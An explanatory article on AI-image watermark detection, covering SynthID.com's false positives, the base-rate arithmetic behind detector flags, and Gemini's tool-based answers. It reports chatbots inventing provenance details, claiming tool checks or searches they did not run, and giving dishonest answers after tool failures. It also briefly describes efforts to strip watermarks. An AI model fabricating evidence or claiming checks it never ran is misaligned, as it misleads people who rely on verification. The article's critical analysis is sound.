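The problem continued after the update, when the public site labelled another photograph as "made or edited with Google AI", this time without any reservation. Órfhlaith Begley, a Sinn Féin MP, had posted it in September from a visit to a care home, and she told Full Fact that it involved no AI. As with the other five photographs, the evidence for this is her word and the lack of anything suspicious in the picture.

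### The claim that watermarks rule out false positives

Some of the launch coverage treated a positive result as conclusive. Engadget reasoned that looking for a watermark, rather than for patterns that suggest AI, "should eliminate the chance of false positives". Tom's Guide wrote that a positive result "can tell you immediately" that an image is AI-generated. Lowyat.NET's *Google Releases SynthID Detector To The Public* said users can be sure that a flagged file is "definitely AI-generated to some degree".

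The argument doesn't work because SynthID's decoder only estimates whether a faint pattern is present in an image. It lacks the built-in checks that make an accidental match nearly impossible when a shop scanner reads a bar code. Like an AI classifier, the decoder looks for patterns, but its target is much more distinctive because a company added it on purpose.

Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran 200 real photographs through OpenAI's own SynthID checker and four AI classifiers. The SynthID checker and two of the classifiers flagged none of the photographs, while the other two classifiers flagged 38 and 22. Engadget's claim is too strong, but SynthID detections do seem more trustworthy than many AI classifiers' flags.

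Ali's result can't show that false positives are very rare, because 200 photographs are too few. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of that size would still contain no false positives about 13% of the time. Ali puts the upper limit on the rate at 1.83%, with 95% confidence. The photographs were also old, uploaded to the photo site Flickr between 2004 and early 2014. Their age makes them reliable examples of images without generative AI, but none had gone through the heavy automatic processing of a 2026 phone. Ali also tested OpenAI's checker, which may use a different threshold from SynthID.com.

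### Google's argument about prior suspicion

Google's main defence was that checking images without any prior suspicion of AI editing raises the chance of finding a false positive. Its spokesperson made this point to Full Fact, and the company repeated it after the Begley result, emphasising checks at scale.

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, shows how far this is true. It gives the chance that a flagged file really has a watermark:

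$$P(\text{watermark}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{t\,b}{t\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

Here $t$ is the true positive rate, $f$ is the false positive rate, and $b$ is the base rate, meaning the share of checked files that are watermarked. The numerator is the share of checked files that the detector flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share it flags by mistake.

Suppose the detector finds 95% of watermarks and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. For every million files that people check, the results would be:

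| Files with a watermark | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 475,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| One in 100 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| One in 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |

Every row assumes the same detector, and only the share of files with a watermark changes. If half the files have a watermark, about one flag in 950 is wrong. If one in 1,000 does, about half the flags are wrong, because the few watermarked files produce about as many flags as the many ordinary photographs.

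Both rates are assumptions, since Google has published neither for SynthID.com. The false positive rate of 0.1% comes from DeepMind's benchmark of SynthID-O. The detection rate of 95% is lower than the benchmark results to allow for damaged files.

The false positive rate matters far more here than the detection rate. If the detector found 99.98% of watermarks, as SynthID-O did after everyday edits of random strength, the figure in the third row would rise only from 49% to 50%. If the false positive rate fell to 0.01%, that figure would rise to 90%. Google has not published the false positive rate, which is the most useful number for someone deciding whether to believe a flag.

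Google's argument is sound as a claim about many checks. Someone who uploads only pictures that already look doubtful, such as a politician with six fingers, is probably checking a group with a high proportion of fakes, so most flags will be right. Full Fact monitored politicians' pictures in general, most of which are presumably ordinary photographs, so a few false alarms are to be expected.

The five cases could fit the assumed rates. If Full Fact checked 5,000 pictures and one in 100 had a watermark, it should have seen about 48 correct flags and five false ones. But Full Fact did not set out to measure how common false positives are, and it doesn't report how many pictures it checked. Five false positives among 500 unmarked pictures would suggest a rate of 1%, ten times the assumed one.

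The argument is weaker as a reply to the politicians. Suspicion doesn't change a photo's score, so Whittome's picture from the tram would have received the same label if a visitor had uploaded it because it looked odd. Suspicion also helps only if it has some basis. A voter who dislikes an MP may suspect everything she posts, but that doesn't make her pictures any more likely to contain a watermark.

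The argument also fits badly with how Google expects people to use SynthID. Anyone can check any file on the website, and the automatic scanning that Gowal and colleagues expect would cover billions of files that nobody has reason to suspect. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a platform that scanned a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag a million of them. At the same rate, even the current million or so daily requests could produce up to 1,000 false alarms a day if nearly all the files were unmarked. Automatic scanning would need a much stricter threshold, which would miss more damaged watermarks.

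Google's other recommendation, to weigh the detector's result alongside other evidence, follows from the table. A second piece of evidence can make a doubtful flag convincing if it doesn't fail for the same reasons. Ali combined the SynthID checker with the four classifiers and found that at least one of the five flagged 28% of the real photographs. Two or more flagged only 2%, and no real photograph was flagged by three. Requiring more flags also caught fewer AI-generated pictures, since 98% had at least one flag, 91.5% had at least two and 69% had at least three. Running Thompson's photograph through both versions of Google's detector doesn't provide such confirmation, because both look for the same watermark.

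Google could also do some of this checking itself. Gowal and colleagues describe fingerprinting, in which a company stores a compact numerical summary of every picture its tools generate. A detector could then require both a watermark and a match with a stored summary. The researchers propose this mainly against forged watermarks, but it should also catch accidental ones, since an unedited photograph of a guide dog would be unlikely to match anything Google's tools had produced. Storing so many summaries is expensive, and chance matches become more common as the collection grows, so a company would eventually have to delete old entries. Google has not indicated that SynthID.com uses such a check.

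### Ten checks a day

Google limits visitors to around ten checks a day, reportedly to stop people from removing the watermark by trial and error. Such an attacker doesn't need to know how the decoder works, only what verdict it gives each time. Gowal and colleagues list query limits among the defences against such attacks. Gemini has a similar quota of about ten images, ten videos and ten audio files in any 24 hours, according to Google's help page.

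More detailed verdicts make such attacks easier. When a picture's result goes from "detected" to "Unsure", the attacker learns that the latest changes are working, which a plain yes or no might not have shown until much later. This may be one reason to withhold the heatmap and confidence rating from the public, although they would also help honest visitors judge a strange result.

The limit also makes it hard for outsiders to measure the false positive rate, which Google hasn't published. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need to test about 3,000 photographs known to be free of watermarks without a single false positive. At ten checks a day, that would take one person 300 days, or thirty volunteers with their own accounts ten days.

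## How Gemini answers questions about an image and how it invents details

Gemini can look for Google's watermark, as SynthID.com does, but a language model writes the answer that users read, which adds ways for the answer to be wrong. Gemini may not run the check, or it may attach the result to the wrong file. Even with the right result, the model can add claims that didn't come from any check, as it seems to have done with the picture of Paxton, Trump and Grimace.

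### From the upload to the answer

Google documents only the beginning and the end of the process. Its help page for the Gemini app says that the user uploads a file and asks a verification question, and Gemini writes a response "based on the results of the verification". Google allows only one file at a time, advises against uploading collages and tells users to crop screenshots tightly around the picture.

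The check seems to be a separate tool that the chatbot can call. In November 2025, Android Authority's *Gemini's getting maybe its most useful upgrade yet* reported a new SynthID entry among Gemini's connected apps. According to BGR's *Gemini Can Now Tell You If An Image Was Made With AI*, users could call it by typing @SynthID in the chat.

Google hasn't explained what makes the chatbot call the tool when nobody types that, but its developer guides describe how Gemini models use tools in general. Google Cloud's *Introduction to function calling* uses a weather service as an example. The model determines whether a question needs a tool and, if so, outputs a short structured request that names the service and the city. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the result to the model, which then completes its answer. In Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, the model also determines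 "when to call specific functions". The SynthID check probably works the same way, although Google could have programmed the app to run it whenever somebody asks about an upload.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, write out such a chain in symbols. Slightly simplified, it is

$$c=M(q,s),\qquad z=D(c),\qquad y=M(q,s,c,z)$$

Here $M$ is the language model, $q$ is the user's question together with the uploaded picture, and $s$ is the company's standing instructions. The model produces a call $c$, which names the tool and the file. The tool $D$, here the detector, returns a result $z$. The model then writes the answer $y$ using $s$, $q$, $c$ and $z$ as input.

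Only $z$ comes from the detector. The answer can go beyond $z$ in the last step, because the model also uses the picture and what it learned in training. Google was describing this step when it announced that Gemini would "use its own reasoning" in these answers. Google hasn't published what the detector passes to the model. It may be little more than "detected", while the answer can run to several paragraphs.

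### Three answers about one White House image

On 22 January 2026, reporters from The Intercept, an American news site, asked Gemini about one picture and got three incompatible answers, which they describe in *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide if Its Own AI Made…*. The White House had posted the picture on X, showing the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. Less than an hour before that post, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene, but with Levy Armstrong looking composed.

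They uploaded the White House image, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version to Gemini and asked about SynthID. Gemini replied that, based on the SynthID results, Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the White House image and its copy. It added that Noem's version appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story that relied on this answer.

A few hours later, a Google spokesperson said the company couldn't reproduce the result, so the reporters tried again. This time Gemini didn't mention SynthID, although the question had named it, and called the White House image "an authentic photograph". Less than an hour later, they got a reply that cited SynthID and stated that the image "was not made with Google AI", though the tool couldn't rule out other companies' AI.

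Gemini was wrong to call the image authentic. The White House didn't dispute that somebody had doctored it, and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the scene, said she hadn't been crying. The most likely explanation is that Gemini didn't run the detector that time and judged the picture by its appearance. The same reply described her as "looking stoic", which fits Noem's photograph but not the one the reporters had asked about. If Noem's file was still in the conversation, Gemini may have answered about the wrong picture.

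The other two answers contradict each other about the watermark, and nobody outside Google can tell which was right. The picture was doctored, but the White House could have used a tool that doesn't add SynthID, and its only comment, that "the memes will continue", didn't name one. The reporters couldn't check for the mark themselves because Google's separate detector was then open only to invited professionals. The detector Gemini used may have reported a nonexistent mark or missed a real one. Anyone can now upload the file to SynthID.com, which would provide better evidence about the picture, but finding out what the detector returned to Gemini that day would require Google's logs.

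The Intercept gave Google the files and a description of its prompt so that the company could look through those logs. The reporters hadn't kept the exact wording, which is a weakness because small changes in a question can affect whether a model calls a tool. Katelin Jabbari, a communications manager at Google, said the company was trying to understand the discrepancy and that nobody there had been able to reproduce the original result. In her last reply, she said she didn't have anything for the reporters.

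One of the answers may also have cited a SynthID result that didn't exist. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs in which 13 models had given wrong answers, and counted how often a model had answered as if a tool had run when none had. The rate was zero for GPT-4o, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for a version of the open model Hermes 3. The test software was partly responsible, because commercial models often wrote the tool request and the final answer together, and the software accepted the answer before running the request. The percentages therefore don't apply to the Gemini app, but a sentence that begins "Based on an analysis using SynthID" doesn't prove that an analysis took place.

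### One verdict for two files

In July 2026, Schenk, a co-founder of Lead Stories, ran a better-controlled test with files whose origin he knew. He had become suspicious when Gemini contradicted itself about a video he was fact-checking. Schenk had Gemini make a picture of a confused-looking robot and turn it into a short video. For comparison, he used a phone photograph and a clip of a confused-looking human fact-checker.

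Schenk opened four chats, two for the images and two for the videos. He started one chat in each pair with the real file and the other with the AI-made one. He asked whether the file had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded its counterpart and asked again. All four times, Gemini gave the second file the same answer as the first. It wrongly reported a watermark in the photograph of the human when he uploaded it after the robot image, and missed the robot image's watermark when he reversed the order. Several of his colleagues reproduced the error with other files. It also carried over between media, with Gemini finding no watermark in a watermarked video uploaded after an unmarked image.

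After each question, a graphic briefly showed that Gemini was contacting a detection tool, so the call itself seems to have worked. Schenk suspects the mix-up arose between the call and the answer. The app may have sent the old file to the detector again, in which case the model correctly reported a result for the wrong picture. Or the detector may have returned the right result, and the model repeated its earlier reply instead. The graphic doesn't show which file the detector received.

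Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and Schenk's testing appeared to confirm this. Until then he had advised people to start a fresh chat for every file. The fix came almost three months before Novak's test. The fault also wouldn't explain his result, because repeating an old verdict can't produce the name of a golf club.

Sethi and colleagues tested what Gemini 2.5 Flash does when a tool returns an unusable result. They asked it for information such as a bank account balance or the status of a flight, and made the tool fail every time. They called an answer dishonest if it stated a value that the result couldn't support or gave a made-up reason for refusing, such as a company policy.

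Across the 688 tasks in the main analysis, 14.1% of the answers were dishonest under a typical set of company instructions. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure. None of the answers was dishonest when the tool returned an explicit error message, but 45.3% were when it reported success but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]".

The SynthID check can also give an unclear result, for instance when a picture has too little detail to hold a watermark. If the detector reports this explicitly, the experiment suggests that Gemini will probably include that in its answer. But if the result looks like an ordinary success with something missing, Gemini may invent what is missing.

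### The photograph that never existed

Gemini's answer about the golf-course picture started correctly but then went wrong. A detected watermark doesn't show whether AI made all of an image or only part of it, and a careful answer would not have gone beyond that.

Gemini's reply treated the image as an edited photograph. It described Grimace as "inserted", which implied an original picture without him, and the next sentence described that picture, including a month and a club. The error is understandable, because Trump and Paxton are real people who could well have met on a golf course, while the purple mascot looks out of place. Many people would also pick Grimace if asked which part of the picture was fake.

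In a test of chatbots on news photographs, Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* found that a mistake about the location often led to mistakes about the date and photographer. Grok placed the 2024 Valencia floods in Venice because someone in the photograph wore a shirt that read "Venice Beach".

*PVFH-Bench* (2026) describes a similar shift in answers to questions that assume something false. One picture showed a folded newspaper, and the question was about a magazine that wasn't there. The model first called the object "a newspaper or a large magazine", then treated it as the magazine and answered the question. The false assumption led the model to substitute the nearest real object for the missing one.

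Novak uploaded the image without typing anything, so the assumption that an original existed came from Gemini. But he then asked to see the original, and the handshake picture Gemini offered fits the pattern well. It showed the right two men but was not the photograph Gemini had described.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a statistical explanation for such fabricated details. Language models learn from huge amounts of text. Some of it follows patterns, such as spelling, which a model can learn to get right. Other facts follow no pattern, such as the birthday of someone who isn't famous, and a model that hasn't seen them often enough can't work them out. The researchers connect the errors a model writes to the errors it would make if it had to sort valid statements from invalid ones:

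$$\text{rate of errors in what it writes}\;\gtrsim\;2\times\text{rate of errors in sorting}$$

Only one of the 365 dates in an ordinary year is a given person's birthday, so a model that can't recognise the right date will usually write a wrong one unless it answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong just after this stage of training.

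The date of the golf-course photograph is an extreme case because no correct date existed. But the training text must contain many genuine captions that name a politician, a place and a month, so the model can easily produce another in the same style.

Later stages of training could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, more than "I don't know" would. If the tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.9 points on average. The researchers also note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be safer. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it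 knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Gemini may instead have taken the details from a web search. Columbia Journalism Review found that chatbots usually describe a picture in words and search for the description, which can match many other pictures. ChatGPT mistook earthquake damage in Morocco for shelling in Ukraine because both photographs showed a partly collapsed kitchen ceiling. A search for Trump and Paxton would find genuine pictures of them, and Gemini could have given Novak's fake the date or place of one of those pictures. Novak doesn't report whether Gemini searched before it first answered, and he quotes no explanation from Google.

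The correct part of Gemini's reply makes the invented part more believable. If a human expert got the first claim right, it would be reasonable to trust the second, because someone who has examined a file closely enough to find signs of AI has probably also learned something about where it came from. Gemini's first claim may have come from the detector and its second from guesswork, but both have the same confident tone. A reader can see at a glance that Grimace is fake, but would have to search photo archives to check for an original. The exact month and the club's full name also make the invented claim look as if it was copied from a record.

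Microsoft's Copilot gave a more extreme example in the Columbia Journalism Review test. Its response to a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar included claims that Copilot had read the file's metadata, run reverse image searches on three services and searched US copyright records. The response named "John Smith" as the photographer and Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow as the location.

### How well chatbots judge pictures by eye

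If Gemini doesn't run the check, or the mark belongs to another company, it bases its answer on the picture itself and what it finds on the web. Several groups have measured how well chatbots do this, and most of the results are poor.

The Columbia Journalism Review's August 2025 test used ten real photographs by news agency photographers. Seven models answered 280 queries between them, and only 14 answers correctly identified the place, date and photographer. Each model also called at least one of the photographs AI-generated. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high, which OpenAI promoted for its visual reasoning, did so for six of the ten.

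Chatbots can also mistake fake pictures for real ones, even when their own maker's tools generated the fakes. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025), an article from the news agency AFP, describes two such mistakes with pictures generated by Google's AI. AI Mode, a chatbot in Google's search engine, called a fake picture of the former Philippine lawmaker Elizaldy Co authentic, and Gemini did the same with a fake picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. The article came out just as Google was adding the watermark check to Gemini, so both mistakes probably happened before ordinary users had it. Google didn't respond to AFP's request for comment.

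A test from January 2026 shows how much the check can help. For *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, made 20 videos of false claims with OpenAI's video generator Sora. They asked Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini two questions about each video. Without Sora's visible logo, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 95% of its answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%, counting refusals as failures. But Gemini recognised all five images made with Google's Nano Banana Pro, even without their visible marks. Five images is a small sample, but the difference makes sense if Gemini could look for SynthID in Google's images and had to judge Sora's videos by other means.

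Google's spokesperson Elijah Lawal replied that the company had "only announced verification for content generated with Google AI for now". That is a fair description of the tool, but Gemini told users in only 10% of the tests that it couldn't detect AI-generated content. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated". ChatGPT mentioned this in 2.5% of the tests.

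*SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 images generated by OpenAI's GPT Image 2, showing things like invoices, exam notices and chat windows. It also included 450 real images of the same kinds to measure false alarms. The table compares some of the models with Hive AI, a commercial AI classifier, and with the majority verdict of human volunteers or annotators who judged pictures by eye.

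| Checker | AI-made images caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 86.3% | 79.6% |
| Hive AI | 75.2% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% |
| Human majority | 63.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 16.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16.7% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never called a real picture fake, but it missed about seven in eight fakes. When it calls a picture of a document AI-generated, it is probably right, but when it calls one real, that is very weak evidence. Llama caught the most fakes by calling nearly everything fake. Claude's result shows that a general-purpose model can do much better, at least with pictures from this one generator.

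The same imbalance appears in videos of disasters and other crises. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted more than 99% of the real videos as real but caught only 2.9% to 4.4% of the fakes, depending on the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught over half of the fakes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its scores on real and fake videos, was about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

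*Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) found that models had no significant advantage in recognising pictures from their own family. The study tested six models on 50 real portraits and 350 from seven image generators. Overall accuracy ranged from 56.8% for ByteDance's Seed 1.6 to 78.8% for GPT-5.2, with Gemini 3 at 69.5%. Gemini 3 scored 67.8% on its own family's newest portraits and 74.3% on those from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.

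According to Salamon and colleagues, the Gemini portraits carried the SynthID watermark, so the watermark doesn't seem to help a model that only looks at the picture. A chatbot also doesn't normally keep a record of every picture its maker's tools have produced. These limits may help explain why Gemini misdescribed an image from Gemini and why Grok failed to suggest Grok as a source.

In the portrait study, one researcher checked the chatbots' explanations for ten images and found none that relied on an invented flaw, even where the verdict was wrong. Models may be more dependable at describing what is visible than at identifying where a picture came from, but the sample was small and no second person checked the researcher's judgements.

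Starting in February 2026, the charity Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutral questions about claims it was about to fact-check. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, most of the models it asked accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked in total, so the error rate is unknown.

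Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, which isn't how most people use Gemini. OpenAI made a similar complaint and added that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the image or video files. These objections are reasonable, and a model reached through a developer channel may also lack the app's watermark check. Google also said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. That is weaker evidence, because Full Fact had published its articles by then, and the chatbots' corrected answers often cited those articles.

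### Fixed sentences and free text

SynthID.com can't invent a golf-course photograph because it only displays one of a few prepared verdicts, none of which includes a place or a date. Its verdicts can still be wrong, as the politicians' photographs suggest. But the wording doesn't change with the visitor's question or earlier uploads, so other people can repeat a disputed check. Full Fact showed Google five pictures with the same apparently wrong label, and Google changed the verdict within days. By contrast, The Intercept had one surprising answer that neither the publication nor Google could reproduce.

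The website also gives visitors much less information than Gemini does. Gemini can identify where in a video it found a watermark, summarise the edit history in a file's content credentials, and answer follow-up questions from someone who doesn't understand the result. It can also point out a hand with six fingers in a picture that has no watermark. But the website can also detect the partners' watermarks, which Gemini can't.

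A chatbot could keep some of this flexibility and still separate evidence from guesses. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, and collected 3,600 answers. They defined a fabricated detail as something concrete, such as a number or a quotation, that depended on evidence the model hadn't received. With ordinary instructions, 28.3% of answers contained one. An instruction to be open about failures cut this to 14.3%, and requiring the model to fill in four fields, for status, evidence, limitation and next action, cut it to 0.8%. The share of useful answers rose at the same time, from 74.9% to 98.8%.

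Gemini wasn't among the six models, and false claims of success were concentrated in tasks that pressed the model for a definite answer or asked it to hide the failure. Novak's upload did neither, since it included no text. But Sethi and colleagues got a similar improvement from Gemini 2.5 Flash by adding one sentence that required the model to state, before answering, whether it had retrieved the value. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%.

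For Novak's picture, a form like this could have given the status as "watermark detected" and the limitation as "cannot tell whether AI made all or part of the image". The model could still have mentioned the photograph from March 2024, but it would have had to enter something in the evidence field to support that claim. Google could also display the detector's own sentence above Gemini's commentary, so that the model would not give the verdict at all.

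## What it means when no watermark is found

SynthID.com correctly found no watermark in the picture of Paxton, Trump and Grimace that Novak had made with Grok, but it should also find none in a real photograph of the three. How much a visitor can learn from such a result depends mainly on how many AI tools add the watermark, and many popular ones don't.

### Four explanations for the same answer

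The message Novak received said it was "unlikely" that a SynthID partner's AI had made the picture. It named two exceptions, pictures made by a company outside the partnership and pictures made before a partner started using the watermark. A missing watermark could also mean that the picture is a real photograph, or that it had a watermark and lost it.

A file's date matters because companies can't watermark copies already in circulation. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced SynthID for images on 19 May 2026 and for audio on 31 July. A ChatGPT picture from April 2026 can therefore be entirely AI-generated and have no SynthID watermark, even though OpenAI is now a partner. People keep sharing old fakes, so this gap will close slowly.

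Ordinary sharing rarely destroys a watermark completely, if DeepMind's benchmark is a fair guide. *Google Opens the Gates of AI Slop Hell* (McKay, 2026) cites an Ars Technica test in which SynthID became harder to detect as the testers kept degrading an image, but by then the picture was "uselessly blurry". Photographing an image on a screen can be a more effective way to evade detection. The European Broadcasting Union (2026), an association of public broadcasters, saw Google's detector miss the watermark in such a photo of a Google AI image.

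Some people also remove watermarks on purpose. McKay mentions two commercial services that claim to defeat SynthID, and a hobbyist who spent weeks using 123,000 pairs of images to develop changes that sometimes fooled the detector. That is a lot of work for one fake, but others can reuse a published method.

A missing visible logo doesn't rule out AI either. In August, Google announced that Gemini users would soon be able to leave the visible mark off their pictures, videos and music, except in countries where the law requires it. The invisible mark stays whether or not the visible one is there.

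*Content provenance*, an OpenAI guide for developers, explains that a "not detected" result means the tool found no supported signals in the file. OpenAI's models may still have generated the file, for instance if somebody stripped its metadata. OpenAI avoids the word "unlikely" in its documentation. Google's stronger wording is defensible for pictures, as the arithmetic below shows, but harder to defend for sound.

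### Which tools add SynthID

SynthID.com covers four companies to different extents. Google adds the watermark to images, video and audio its tools generate. OpenAI adds it to images from ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and its developer service, and to supported audio. OpenAI's list doesn't include video, and the EBU reported after the summer that OpenAI's checker couldn't yet handle videos made with the company's tools. Journalists were checking screenshots from the videos instead.

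Nvidia's partnership is narrower. Richardson and Kohli said it covers video from Cosmos, a family of models that simulate the physical world, which developers use to train robots and self-driving cars. Few political fakes are likely to come from Cosmos. Kakao's watermarks probably matter most in South Korea.

Google named Apple as a partner in July, and Engadget describes the company as a participant in SynthID, but SynthID.com can't yet identify Apple's images. If Apple's tools already add the watermark, the site may report no watermark in pictures that have one.

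ElevenLabs has already begun to add SynthID watermarks, as Google's partners had promised. Fletcher, in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, announced that the company had started with speech generated by its free users and would extend this to all its audio over the following weeks. But ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated by ElevenLabs?* warns that the SynthID checks in Gemini, Search and Chrome can't yet detect its watermarks. SynthID.com probably can't either, since it lists only the four companies as detectable. A voice cloned with ElevenLabs could therefore have an intact SynthID watermark and still get the answer that a partner's AI is unlikely to have made it.

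Meta embeds its own watermark, called Content Seal. According to Engadget, Microsoft and Anthropic have also begun to add their own watermarks to AI media but don't offer the public a way to check for them. Midjourney, Stability and xAI remain outside the partnership, as do the open-weight image models that people run at home.

Images from open-weight models are the hardest to watermark reliably. SynthID's encoder is separate from the image model, so someone who runs the whole process on their own computer can leave the encoder out. A watermark built into the model itself would be harder to avoid, but DeepMind decided against that design.

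### The other companies' checkers

Google's website is one of several public checkers, each of which looks for its own set of signals.

| Company | Signals | Files accepted | Whose media it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | Images, video, audio | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao |
| OpenAI | SynthID, content credentials | Images, audio, PDFs | OpenAI |
| ElevenLabs | SynthID, a speech classifier | Audio | ElevenLabs |
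| Meta | Content Seal | Images, video, audio | Meta's newest image models |
| ByteDance (TikTok) | Invisible watermarks, content credentials | Images, video | TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance tools |

(The last column gives Meta's coverage for images, which is what outsiders have tested.)

Two checkers that use the same watermarking technology can detect different watermarks. OpenAI's checking page accepts any picture but reports only signals from OpenAI's own tools. ElevenLabs says its detector won't find SynthID marks from Google, Nvidia or OpenAI. Someone who finds nothing with one "SynthID checker" may need to try two more.

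Meta previewed its checker in July 2026, together with its new image generator, Muse Image. Reuters tested the checker the same week with 40 images from that generator. The checker verified all 40 originals, according to *Meta AI Image Detector Fails To Identify Some Of Its Own Cropped AI Pictures*, NDTV's copy of the Reuters story. After Reuters cropped each image to between a third and a half of its original size, the checker failed to verify 22 of them (55%).

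Meta had written on its website that the tool could identify its AI images even after cropping. The company told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may remove the signal. Heavy cropping, such as removing half or more of a picture, isn't unusual. People do it to cut out a caption or to turn a wide picture into a portrait of one person.

Only 40 attempts were made, 22 of which failed, so the true failure rate for crops like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. Even at 40%, a negative result from Meta's tool would be weak evidence about a cropped picture. The test also doesn't show how SynthID would have performed, because Meta's pictures don't carry it.

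The checker can identify images from Meta's latest Muse Image models but not from its earlier ones, according to Engadget. As with OpenAI's pictures from before May, a visitor can't tell from the company's name alone whether an image has a watermark to find.

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, launched its preview with less publicity. It covers media from TikTok, the video editor CapCut and three other ByteDance products. ByteDance warns that its tool can miss files that have lost their metadata, have a degraded watermark, or predate the signals. The EBU thought it too early to judge how well the tool works.

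### How often an unmarked image is still AI-made

An example shows the combined effect of these gaps. Suppose people check 10,000 suspicious images, of which 5,000 are AI-made. Half of the AI-made images carry a SynthID mark that the site can read, and the detector finds 95% of those marks.

There are then 5,000 AI-made images, of which 2,500 have the watermark. The detector finds 2,375 of these and misses 125. The other 2,500 never had a watermark, so 2,625 AI-made images produce no detection. Neither do the 5,000 real images, ignoring the few that the detector would flag by mistake. An image with no detection is therefore AI-made in 2,625 of 7,625 cases, or about 34%.

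This is Bayes' rule again, applied to files that the detector did not flag:

$$P(\text{AI-made}\mid\text{no detection})=\frac{a\,(1-c\,t)}{1-a\,c\,t}$$

Here $a$ is the share of checked images that are AI-made, $c$ (coverage) is the share of AI-made images that carry a readable mark, and $t$ is the share of those marks that the detector finds.

The negative result lowers the chance that one of these images is AI-made from 50% to 34%, which is far from enough to show that the image is a photograph. The next table varies the coverage and keeps the other two assumptions the same.

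| AI-made images with a readable mark | AI-made images found | AI-made images not found | Chance that an image with no detection is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 20% | 950 | 4,050 | 45% |
| 50% | 2,375 | 2,625 | 34% |
| 80% | 3,800 | 1,200 | 19% |
| All | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |

The first row applies to anyone who already suspects Grok. Grok's pictures have no SynthID mark, so looking for one doesn't help determine whether Grok made the picture.

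If SynthID.com found every mark at 50% coverage, the figure would fall only from 34% to 33%. Persuading more companies to take part would increase the value of a negative result far more than improving the detector would.

The site's "unlikely" can be accurate and still mislead people. In the example, only 125 of the 7,625 images with no detection (1.6%) came from a tool that adds the mark, so it is unlikely that a given one did. But most visitors want to know whether an image came from any AI tool, and the chance of that is twenty times as high.

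Nobody knows the coverage, because Google has counted its own marked files but there is no matching count for everyone else's tools. The relevant figure is coverage among the pictures that people find suspicious enough to check, which may be quite different from coverage among all AI images. Someone planning a political deception can choose a generator that adds no watermark, so coverage may be lowest for the most harmful fakes. But many people who make fakes don't seem to bother. The widely shared pictures of Trump kissing a woman on a golf course had an OpenAI watermark, although plenty of generators that add no watermark were available.

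What a negative result means also depends on how likely the image was to be AI-made before the check. If 90% of the checked images are AI-made, an image with no detected watermark still has an 83% chance of being AI-made. If only 10% are, the chance is about 5.5%. A picture of a politician with six fingers is still suspicious after SynthID.com finds nothing, and an ordinary picture of a village fête was probably real before anyone checked it.

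A second checker helps if it covers different tools. Suppose another 20% of the AI-made images carry Meta's mark, and visitors also run every picture through Meta's checker. If the checker finds all of those marks, the 34% falls to 25%. If every picture has been cropped like those in Reuters' test and the checker finds only 45% of the marks, it falls to 30%.

Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that catching 90% of cases would still be a great leap from zero. In the example, checkers that together caught 90% of all AI-made images, including those from companies that add no mark, would bring the figure down to 9%. Catching 90% of only the marked images would not be enough.

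### What content credentials can add

None of these watermarks can show that a picture is a real photograph. Content credentials can provide evidence of that when a camera attaches them. In May 2026, Richardson and Kohli announced them for video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. Meta was to start using credentials to label camera-captured pictures on Instagram.

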